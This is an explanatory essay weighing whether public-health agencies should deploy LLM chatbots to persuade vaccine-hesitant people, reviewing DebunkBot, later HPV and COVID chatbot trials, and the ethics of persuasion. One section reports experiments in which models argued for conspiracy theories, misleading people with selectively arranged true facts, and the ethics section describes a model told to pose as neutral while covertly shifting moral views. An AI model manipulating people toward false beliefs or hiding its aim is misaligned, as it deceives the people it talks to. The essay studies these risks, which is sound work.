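# Should public-health agencies use AI chatbots to persuade vaccine-hesitant people?

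## The proposal and the DebunkBot experiments behind it

Vaccine hesitancy means delaying or refusing an available vaccine, or being unsure about taking it. In 2019, the World Health Organization listed it among ten threats to global health. Some hesitant people worry about side effects, some doubt that they need the vaccine, and others distrust the government that recommends it or the company that makes it. Leaflets give them all the same text, and doctors can address each person's concerns only for as long as an appointment lasts.

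A large language model (LLM) might fill that gap. LLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. They can respond to whatever reason a person types in, at any hour, and can talk with many people at once. The proposal is therefore that public-health agencies offer LLM chatbots to people who doubt vaccines or believe false health claims, to try to change their minds.

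Much of the interest in the proposal goes back to an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024 as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They built a chatbot, now known as DebunkBot, to hold debunking dialogues, in which an AI answers a person's own stated reasons for a false belief with counterevidence. The beliefs were conspiracy theories, some of them about COVID-19, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone got vaccinated.

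### Who has proposed what

The researchers suggested two uses in their article. Search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with an AI summary that invites the user to reply, and AI-run social media accounts could respond to people who post false claims. Popular Science's *How an AI 'debunkbot' can change a conspiracy theorist's mind* (2024) also reported their ideas for a bot in the Reddit forums where conspiracy theorists gather and Google adverts that lead from a search term to the chatbot. Rand has also mentioned the doctor's office as a place to correct mistaken ideas about vaccination. Part of this already exists. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that anyone can use debunkbot.com for free, and that the team has built bots for the social network Bluesky that check a post when someone tags them.

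People in public health have taken up the idea in a milder form. In early 2026 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending several childhood vaccines universally and left parents and clinicians to decide together. In response, the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* proposed chatbots that parents could consult before the visit, so that they arrive with better questions. It recommends that such tools rest on evidence, state uncertainty clearly and protect privacy, and that agencies judge them by health outcomes rather than by how long people chat. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports that health care systems are increasingly considering LLM chatbots for vaccine communication, despite little evidence that they improve on existing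 materials.

Every version that uses a website or an advert depends on the doubter starting the conversation. Costello and his co-authors thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would do so. Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, predicted in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that the chatbots would become the subject of new conspiracy theories and scare away the people they were meant for.

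### The experiment step by step

Costello and colleagues tested DebunkBot in a randomized trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. The participants were American adults who took online surveys for money. The researchers ran the trial twice, with small changes the second time.

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory that they found credible, in their own words, and then the evidence that had convinced them.
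2. GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, condensed the answer into one sentence. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis left out anyone who started below 50.
3. Chance sent about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue. The model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to argue them out of the belief. The other 40% formed the comparison group and chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.
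4. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again.

All participants knew they were talking to an AI, but this seems to matter little for the result. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the effect also appeared when participants thought the AI was a human.

The main result was that belief fell by about 20% from its starting level. If a hypothetical participant began with a rating of 80 for the claim that a government agency hid deaths from a vaccine, a 20% fall would bring it to 64. That is a sizable change in under ten minutes, but the participant would still think the claim more likely true than false.

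Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the dialogue group than in the comparison group in the first run, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These averages include people whose belief changed a lot and others whose belief hardly changed. In the first run, 27% of the dialogue group rated their belief below 50 afterward, compared with 2% of the comparison group. Popular Science wrote that around a quarter had "disavowed their conspiracy theory entirely", which is too strong, because a person who goes from 70 to 45 has only become unsure.

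For a health agency, the results by topic and by person matter more than the average. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points relative to the comparison group, so the effect extended beyond theories about the moon landings and the Kennedy assassination. The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world (about 6 points) and among people with little trust in institutions or in generative AI. The smaller effect among people who distrust institutions is a problem for the proposal, because that distrust is one of the main reasons people refuse vaccines.

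When the researchers recontacted participants from the first run after 10 days and after two months, their belief had not, on average, risen again. About 14% did not answer. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their old rating, a difference of nearly 13 points remained. Two months is long for a study of persuasion, but these results are all ratings on a survey scale. The second run asked about behaviour, but measured only stated intentions. Participants said they would be more willing to unfollow accounts that promote the theory, while a drop in their willingness to join a protest supporting it was too small to distinguish from chance.

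The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker, who examined 128 claims from a set of example conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if the claims had been drawn at random, finding none false would be compatible with about 2 in 100 of the chatbot's claims being false, and a national health agency would be answerable for a very large number of claims. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra mind-control experiments. The dialogues did not detectably lower belief in these conspiracies, though the group was so small that the estimate is very rough.

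### Errors in the published data

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study, which it had published. Journals use these notices to warn readers about a possible problem they are still looking into. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the reported values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the article and the published analysis code applied the rules for screening participants differently, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data, and said its results match the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

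Costello told Retraction Watch, for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that "none of the findings or conclusions will change". The authors had reported the problem to the journal themselves, a few months after the study won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, an award from the association that publishes *Science*.

The corrected data followed on 29 September 2026 in an updated version of the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It holds 2,094 screened participants, 748 from the first run and 1,346 from the second, compared with the 2,190 reported in the article. The primary analyses use only the 2,044 who gave a rating both before and after the conversation. Costello and colleagues again estimated that belief fell by about 20% and again found the drop two months later. The archive also reveals a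 smaller discrepancy. The article said the main calculation used robust standard errors, which estimate uncertainty with fewer assumptions, but the original code used ordinary ones, and the correction keeps them. This changes only the margin of error around the average.

*Science* had apparently not published the correction itself by early December 2026. Until it does, the claim that all the findings still stand comes only from the authors, and the point results above (16.8, 12.3 and the rest) come from the uncorrected article. Funding proposals that cite the study should use the corrected counts and mention the notice.

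New data are a better test than even a careful reanalysis, because they are not affected by errors in the original data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not an author, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The original group has also repeated the basic design several times. The main effect therefore looks sound, although its size varies considerably between experiments.

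Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) found one of the smaller effects in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Within days of each event, they recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Debunking dialogues lowered belief by about 7 points in each case compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. A second comparison group read a fixed list of the known facts, and the dialogues lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did. This comparison is closer to the choice a health agency faces, because agencies already have fact sheets, although a vaccine leaflet would be more polished than a bare list of facts about a shooting.

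### Why the conversations change minds

DebunkBot's results suggested that earlier corrections of conspiracy beliefs had failed because they were too general and missed the particular evidence a believer had in mind. Before 2024, many psychologists had explained these beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for certainty or control, which implied that facts should do little to change them. But the results might also be due to the LLM's politeness, patience or fluency.

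*Just the facts* reports an experiment that tried to separate these explanations. Its 1,297 participants talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the debunking dialogue. Belief fell when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when the AI kept its replies short, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. It did not fall when the AI had to persuade without presenting counterevidence. With about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but other findings also suggest that the counterevidence mattered. Only the AI's reasoning-based strategies accounted for a significant part of the change in belief, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's evidence.

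Rand gave The Wall Street Journal an example. People who think the US government staged the 11 September 2001 attacks often say that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. That is true, but steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, and a weakened frame can collapse without melting. Most human debaters do not have this fact ready, let alone answers to the objections that follow.

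If evidence is what persuades people, the method should be weaker when less evidence is available. The experiments on breaking news fit this. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it does with older conspiracy theories, and more on advising caution until more was known. Belief in the conspiracy theories still fell, but trust in the official explanation did not rise. An agency could face the same shortage of evidence in the first weeks of a new outbreak.

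The result may also not carry over to vaccines, because many worries about them are more plausible than conspiracy theories. In the same interview, Rand called conspiracy theories "particularly vulnerable to evidence", because most of them are highly implausible. Vaccines do have side effects, and a parent who asks whether a healthy child needs a particular dose may be asking a reasonable question about a small benefit. A chatbot cannot refute such a worry as it can a claim about steel beams. It can supply numbers and context, but the person may weigh these and still decline the vaccine.

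### The same method in reverse

In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Bonnefon and Bago welcomed the 2024 study as evidence that a technology notorious for spreading misinformation could also reduce it. The study did not establish whether an LLM can talk people into a false belief just as easily.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that their belief could rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned the LLM to argue for or against the theory. According to an automated fact-check, 91% of these theories were false. After the final ratings, the researchers told participants if the AI had misled them and used a second conversation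 to correct the false claims.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the 0–100 scale, for the models that mostly argued their assigned side.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
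| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one behind DebunkBot, raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and that its ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. The technique is dual-use, meaning that it can serve harmful purposes as well as the intended one. However, the largest shifts were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

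Participants also could not reliably tell the debunking AI from the misleading one. In the experiments with the first two versions of GPT-4o, they rated the misleading AI as more informative and less adversarial, and its arguments as stronger. The ratings favoured the debunking AI when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model had argued its assigned side. An agency would therefore learn little from user satisfaction ratings about whether its chatbot's claims are true.

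Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where people had started. But it took place immediately, and the researchers knew exactly which false claims the person had just heard. People misled by a chatbot at home don't get this kind of follow-up.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments did more to prevent the harm. It cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left debunking almost as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. The remaining rise in belief came largely from true statements selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The 2024 fact-check of DebunkBot assessed its claims one by one, and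 a chatbot can pass such a check and still mislead.

In the fourth experiment the researchers compared models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was assigned to do so. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in some it refused. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was assigned to persuade. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88% to 97% of cases. An agency therefore cannot assume that a leading model will resist if someone changes its instructions, and would have to test the model it means to use.

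## Whether chatbots raise vaccination more than existing materials

DebunkBot lowered people's ratings on a belief scale, but an agency that pays for a vaccine chatbot wants more people vaccinated. Trials can measure intention, which is what people say they will do about a vaccine, and uptake, which is whether they get it. One survey question is enough to measure intention, and many chatbot trials measure only that. But people often don't do what they intended, so a large rise in intention can come with little or no rise in uptake.

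The comparison group in a study matters as much as the outcome it measures, because almost any clear information about a vaccine should do better than none. A chatbot is only worth adding if it does better than an agency's existing leaflets and web pages, or reaches people who don't read them.

### Scripted chatbots for COVID-19 vaccines

Most early vaccine chatbots were scripted, meaning they picked replies from a fixed set written by people. In a French trial with 701 participants, Altay and colleagues let one group choose common questions about COVID-19 vaccines and read a scripted chatbot's answers. Joi (2021), in *Are chatbots better than humans at fighting vaccine hesitancy?*, reports that 145 of the 338 people in that group had a positive attitude to the vaccine before the chat and 199 did afterward. The number who did not want it fell from 123 (36%) to 99 (29%).

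The chatbot group improved more than the comparison group, but the comparison was weak. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, point out that the comparison group read only 90 words from a government website, while the chatbot group saw much more information and tended to spend longer on it. To test whether the chat format itself had helped, Brand and Stafford recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against the vaccines or neutral. Everyone read four dialogues of 200 to 500 words, based on the French chatbot's script. Half the participants chose their questions, and the other half got questions at random.

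The share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44%, and choosing the questions made no detectable difference. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so some of the fall may have another cause, such as participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even so, the result suggests that the French chatbot worked mainly because it gave people more to read. Neither study let people type their own questions, which is the main thing an LLM adds.

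Other early results were less encouraging. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) reports trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore in the first half of 2022. Participants were responsible for children or older relatives who were unvaccinated or had put off vaccination. One group used a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot for a week and the other did not.

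The chatbot seemed to help in Thailand, where 4% of parents who used it lost confidence that the vaccines were effective, compared with 17% of non-users. But in Hong Kong, 26% of users became less willing to vaccinate their child, compared with 12% of non-users. In Singapore, 29% of users lost confidence in the vaccines' safety, compared with 10% of non-users.

These figures are weak evidence of either benefit or harm. The Singapore result rests on 13 of 45 parents and 5 of 50, the researchers tested many outcomes, and only 748 of the 2,045 people assigned to groups remained in the analysis. Chance or selective dropout could explain any of the differences. But an agency should not assume that a chatbot can do no harm.

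*Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication* (Passanante 2023) reviewed research published before August 2022 and found only six vaccine chatbots whose effect on attitudes or behaviour had been evaluated. Two of the six were people typing behind a chatbot interface. Only the French chatbot had been tested in a randomized trial, and its advantage over the comparison group may have shrunk with time. The review found no chatbot that had made people more hesitant, but its search ended before the Hong Kong and Singapore results came out.

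### LLM chatbots and the HPV vaccine

Three larger trials have since tested LLM chatbots, all on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical and other cancers. The vaccine prevents about 90% of these cancers. Health services offer it to adolescents, so parents usually decide. The HPV vaccine has caused less political division than the COVID-19 vaccines.

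*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the only one of the three trials in which the chatbot group took more steps toward vaccination. The trial covered 2,671 parents of girls in 180 classes at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui province. The researchers randomly assigned 90 classes to the chatbot and 90 to usual care, meaning any existing local promotion of the vaccine. Parents in the chatbot classes had access to it for two weeks and received regular reminders to use it.

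After two weeks, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the usual-care group. Most of these were bookings, as only 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the usual-care group (0.1%) had received a dose. The trial was too short to show how many appointments led to a dose.

The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. About 74% of the chatbot group were willing at the start, and the willing share fell slightly in both groups. However, 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other group. The chatbot group's scores on a ten-point test of HPV knowledge also improved by 0.7 points more than the other group's. The chatbot most likely led already willing parents to act and persuaded few doubters.

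The reminders may have caused some of the effect. Hou and colleagues could confirm that 1,051 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had talked to the chatbot. Their figures imply that 6.6% of these confirmed users booked or vaccinated, compared with 9.5% of the other 243 parents. If the conversations caused the whole effect, the confirmed users should have had the higher rate. However, some of the 243 probably did use the chatbot, perhaps through a relative's phone, and the difference could easily be chance.

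*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a trial with 7,368 Americans recruited online in October 2025. Some had unvaccinated children of the right age and others had no children yet. All had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant talked to GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or talked to the same model about something unrelated.

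Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine conversation raised intention to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while the brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. The chatbot's lead of about two points could be due to chance, even in a trial of this size. The chatbot did produce more changes of over 30 points, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The trial measured intention right after the conversation and did not track whether the children were vaccinated.

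It also included a much larger accuracy check than the one on DebunkBot. A separate AI model with web search examined all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims and judged 0.4% of them, about 60, medically inaccurate.

Sehgal and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to an agency's actual choice. They published it in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026, and *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, a 2025 preprint, describes it in more detail. The participants were 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether the child had. (Some accounts give 930, the number left after the researchers removed incomplete and doubtful responses.) On average, the participants rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

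About a week after that first survey, a quarter of the parents read their own government's HPV material, which was 589 to 680 words long. Half talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. In one of the two chatbot groups, it wrote in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, while in the other it kept to three sentences per message. Parents in all three groups had to spend at least three minutes on the task. The remaining quarter saw no message.

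The table shows how many points higher intention to vaccinate was than in the no-message group, on the 0–100 scale. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | +13.5 | +6.1 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 | +3.3* | +3.7* |
| Chatbot, short replies | +8.4 | +3.8 | +3.0* |

The official material did at least as well as either chatbot at every point, and immediately after the task it was clearly ahead of the short-reply version. After 45 days, only the official material was still distinguishable from no message. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, as saying that the effect of the web page "actually lasted longer". But this is weak evidence for his claim, because when the researchers compared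 the official material directly with the chatbots at 45 days, the differences were two to three points and could have been chance.

None of the three interventions detectably increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, but the trial could not rule out an effect. Only 82 children in the trial had received the vaccine by day 45, and the estimate for the usual-style chatbot is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of vaccination to odds more than three times as high. The trial could not have reliably detected a gain as small as the Chinese study's increase in doses received, about 1.2 percentage points.

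### Why the results differ

Different comparison groups explain much of the disagreement between studies. Chatbots did well against an unrelated chat, usual care or no message, and about as well as a good leaflet. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Guntuku told Penn Engineering. Among the HPV studies, the one exception is an earlier American trial mentioned by Sehgal and colleagues. A GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure in that trial, but parents spent far longer with the chatbot.

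A leaflet can match a conversation about the HPV vaccine, even though debunking dialogues about the Trump and Kirk shootings beat a list of facts. This may be because worries about the HPV vaccine are easier to predict. The parents in the three-country trial gave the most weight to side effects, to vaccination being a family decision, and to their child not being sexually active. A leaflet can answer the common medical worries in advance, whereas believers in a conspiracy theory vary more in the evidence they rely on.

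The amount of information may matter too. In the same trial, the usual-style chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation and the short-reply version about 370, while parents typed only 63 on average. The usual-style chatbot was therefore much like a leaflet written for one reader. Parents found it more empathetic than the official material, but this did not make it more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, conversations that relied on evidence and trusted experts were associated with higher intention to vaccinate afterward, and those that relied on personalized empathy with lower intention. This could be because the chatbot offered more empathy to parents who were more reluctant to begin with.

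Parents in China had two weeks of access, but the typical parent logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes. Length of use therefore probably explains little of the difference from the three-minute sessions. The larger difference is that the Chinese parents could return with more questions and received reminders that kept the subject in their minds.

In China, action increased without any rise in willingness, while the three-country trial found a rise in intention but no detectable rise in vaccination. An American parent who changes their mind may still have to find a doctor, arrange a visit and take time off work. "Vaccination is more than a communication problem," said Alison Buttenheim, a researcher on the trial. A chatbot that only argues for the vaccine doesn't help with these obstacles.

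China's vaccine programme also differs. Parents there mostly paid for the vaccine, at about $48 a dose for the domestic version and $183 for the imported one, and fewer than 5% of girls aged 9 to 14 had received it. With coverage so low, many willing parents had not yet had their daughters vaccinated. Hou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply where the vaccine is free and schools routinely offer it. In such places, parents of unvaccinated children are more likely to have refused it.

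Finally, all the participants had agreed to join a study. Class teachers recruited the Chinese parents, and the other two trials recruited people who sign up for online surveys. Even so, in the three-country trial, 39 parents in one chatbot group and 33 in the other began the session but did not answer the main question afterward, compared with 9 in the group with official material. The American trial found no such difference between its chatbot and its brochure. An agency would also invite people who never join studies, and no trial has measured how many of them would use a chatbot.

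### Chatbots that do more than persuade

The best evidence that a chatbot can raise uptake more than existing materials comes from a trial of a chatbot that didn't use an LLM. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, recruited 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over who had never had the pneumococcal vaccine, which is free for them. In four monthly sessions on WhatsApp, the chatbot asked half of them whether they planned to get vaccinated and sent a three-minute video suited to their answer. People who were ready got the addresses and opening hours of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place to go. Participants could also ask questions, which the chatbot answered from a prepared database.

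The comparison group received videos of the same length, containing information the Hong Kong government was already spreading. A year after the sessions ended, 29.4% of the chatbot group had been vaccinated, compared with 18.7% of the comparison group. Everyone who reported being vaccinated sent a photograph of the receipt. At these rates, an agency would gain one extra vaccination for about every nine people in the programme, although the plausible range is about 5 to 48 people.

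This was a small trial in one city, and it cannot separate the effect of the tailored videos from that of the practical help or the answers to questions. Wang and colleagues also cite a similar chatbot in Pakistan that answered caregivers' questions about childhood vaccines, but children of users were no more likely to get the pneumococcal vaccine than children of non-users. Still, the Hong Kong trial compared a chatbot with realistic material and checked uptake over a long period, and none of the LLM trials did both. Guntuku's team now hopes to test LLM chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and communicate with clinicians.

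### What 10,000 invitations might achieve

Defenders of chatbots can reasonably reply to the leaflet comparison that hardly anyone would read an official web page for three minutes outside a paid study. Neil Sehgal, the lead author of the three-country trial, asked whether hesitant parents would spend that long on the CDC's page. "Maybe, maybe not; chatbots are certainly more interactive," he told Penn Engineering. Parents in his trial chose to spend over a minute longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the official text. In Hong Kong, 80% of the chatbot group completed at least one session, compared with 58% of the group that received the standard videos.

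If a chatbot holds people's attention better, it could produce more vaccinations than a leaflet that is equally persuasive to those who read it. But the trial paid parents to chat for three minutes too, and starting a conversation takes more effort than glancing at a page. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign ordinary parents to be offered one or the other, then count vaccinations among everyone invited, including those who ignore the invitation. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes two planned trials that would provide some of this evidence. An online trial will compare an HPV chatbot with a CDC pamphlet, and the other will take place in clinical settings in Baltimore, including pediatricians' offices.

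Until such results exist, an agency can roughly estimate the number of extra vaccinations by multiplying the number of people invited, the share who use the chatbot, and the gain in uptake among those users. For example, if it invites 10,000 parents and 10% of them use the chatbot, it will have 1,000 users. The 10% is an illustrative assumption that no trial supports.

- **With the Chinese effect:** The gain was 7.1% minus 1.8%, or 5.3 percentage points. Among 1,000 users, that is about 53 more children who are vaccinated or have an appointment. Counting only doses received within the two weeks, the gain is about 12.
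- **With no gain over a leaflet:** If the same 1,000 parents would otherwise have read a leaflet that works equally well, the chatbot adds no vaccinations.

Even if the 10% is right, the margin of error in the Chinese trial would put the figure of 53 anywhere between about 27 and 90. That figure also measures the gain over usual care, and a leaflet with two weeks of reminders might have achieved part of that gain. The figure of zero assumes that all the chatbot's users would have read the leaflet, but the chatbot could still raise vaccination among those who would not.

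The share of parents who use the chatbot matters as much as its effect on them. The effect found in China would yield about 11 more vaccinations or bookings per 10,000 invitations if 2% of invited parents used the chatbot, and about 265 if half did. An agency could measure its own share cheaply by sending a few thousand invitations before committing to a full programme.

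## When a health agency may try to change a person's mind

Even if a chatbot clearly raised vaccination rates, a health agency would need to justify using public money and its authority to change what citizens think. Few bioethicists have written about this use of chatbots, and Passanante concluded in 2023 that studies of vaccine chatbots had not adequately addressed the ethics of using them. Most of the relevant arguments therefore come from an older debate about leaflets and advertising campaigns.

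### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Ethicists usually define persuasion as influence through reasons. People can inspect a persuader's reasons and reject them, as Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, and coercion uses threats or extreme pressure.

By these definitions, a debunking dialogue is persuasion, because it relies on evidence and the person can disagree or leave. But Brown (2024) argues in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* that the usual definition overlooks how persuaders select their reasons. They choose the outcome in advance and pick reasons that lead to it, so they can give a distorted picture even when every reason is genuine. One of Brown's examples is a doctor who talks at length about a treatment's benefits and hardly mentions its drawbacks.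 Brown would call this persuasion and accept that it may also be manipulative. Informing, by contrast, aims at an accurate and balanced understanding and leaves the decision open.

A debunking dialogue has a goal set in advance, and the two sides are unequal. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot that wrote in its usual style produced about 13 words for every word a parent typed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than skilled humans (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Esther Boissin, a researcher at Cornell University, told PsyPost that a human with the same knowledge could probably change beliefs about as much, but would find it extremely difficult to assemble so much information in real time (Dolan, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 2025).

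Patients consult doctors because doctors know more, so unequal knowledge is not wrong in itself, but it becomes a problem if people stop testing what they hear. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An LLM wrote all the replies, but participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a human. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something that could not be persuaded. People who give up arguing because of this have not weighed the reasons as fully as the definition of persuasion assumes.

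### Should an agency inform or persuade?

Brown makes the best case that agencies should only inform people. Official health advice looks neutral because of its moderate tone and scientific language, and many readers expect it to be balanced. An agency that selects evidence to get a particular result exploits this expectation, so Brown calls this kind of persuasion "sneaky". A car buyer who expects a salesman to keep quiet about a car's flaws still expects a friend to mention them. The objection applies with some force to chatbots, because many people already use them to look things up. However, Brown objects to persuasion disguised as information and does not conclude that open persuasion is always wrong.

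Others defend persuasion within limits. Rossi and Yudell (2012), in *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, concluded that persuasion is sometimes a problem, but not inherently one. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, say that informing and persuading are both reasonable goals. They think persuasion is easier to justify when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, when the risk is large, and when the choice affects other people.

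The evidence so strongly favors the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that there may be little difference between informing parents and persuading them. With breast cancer screening, it is unclear for some women whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, so a message meant to raise attendance will differ a lot from one meant to help a woman decide. The HPV vaccine is much closer to the measles vaccine in this respect.

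Defenders of persuasion can also argue that false beliefs limit autonomy. A parent who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour that it causes infertility is not making the choice they think they are making. Oxman and colleagues take this point seriously, but deny that it entitles authorities to manipulate anyone. The argument supports correcting the rumour, but it gives no reason to keep pressing a parent who knows the facts and still prefers to wait.

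An agency could therefore let its chatbot argue against false claims but only inform people about the decision to get vaccinated. This may make the chatbot only slightly less effective. In *Just the facts*, debunking still worked when it only informed people, and so did replacing the conversation with a single tailored message.

### When a conversation becomes manipulation

Some people in public health admit that they manipulate. Kim Witte, a health communication researcher, wrote that "our ultimate goal is to manipulate people into practicing healthy behaviors". In *The Manipulative Nature of Health Communication Research*, she called for ethical strategies for doing so. A chatbot offers more opportunities for manipulation than a leaflet because it can adapt to each person.

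Selective evidence is the most familiar kind of manipulation. Oxman and colleagues say that withholding a well-documented, serious side effect is manipulative even if the vaccine's benefits far outweigh its harms. Comparing a relative risk with an absolute one is harder to spot. Brown gives the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The benefit sounds 250 times larger than the harm, but the 25% is a share of the patient's existing risk. If 4 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury for every 1,000 patients.

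Rules against exaggeration often bind companies but not agencies. Oxman and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration made the producers of two flu drugs, Relenza and Tamiflu, state on the label that the drugs had not been proven to reduce complications, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could still claim that they did.

Tailoring arguments to the individual is harder to judge. A chatbot that answers the worry a person has typed is doing what a good nurse would do. It is different if the chatbot infers that someone is anxious or prone to guilt and picks the argument most likely to exploit that. Passanante points out that good privacy practice keeps chatbots from collecting the medical history and religious beliefs that a sound personal recommendation would need. A chatbot is therefore better at answering a parent's question than at telling that parent what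 to do.

An LLM can also write that it understands how frightening a decision is. A polite acknowledgement does little harm, but feigned empathy can win more trust than the evidence justifies. An agency does not need feigned empathy, because debunking dialogues persuade people mainly through evidence.

Finally, an agency might hide its aim. According to *Just the facts*, participants in the 2024 DebunkBot study expected a neutral AI. Researchers may have good reason to withhold their purpose during an experiment, but an agency talking to the public does not. In an extreme example from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a model to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while pushing people's moral ratings in a direction it was not to reveal.

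### Protecting an adult, a child or other people

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Critics object that competent adults are entitled to take risks with their own health, and that the state should not wear them down until they agree. This objection is strongest for vaccines that protect only the recipient, such as the tetanus vaccine. An agency can reply that a conversation, unlike a mandate, leaves the choice with the individual. This reply is good if people start the conversation themselves, but weaker if the chatbot keeps messaging them.

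When parents decide whether to vaccinate a child, the child bears most of the risk of refusal. Persuading the parents is meant to protect the child, so it is not paternalism toward them, and the agency has a stronger reason to make sure they know the facts. But parents have authority over their child's care and usually know the child far better than an agency does. Children old enough for the HPV vaccine may also have their own views, which an agency will not learn from a chatbot that talks only to the parent.

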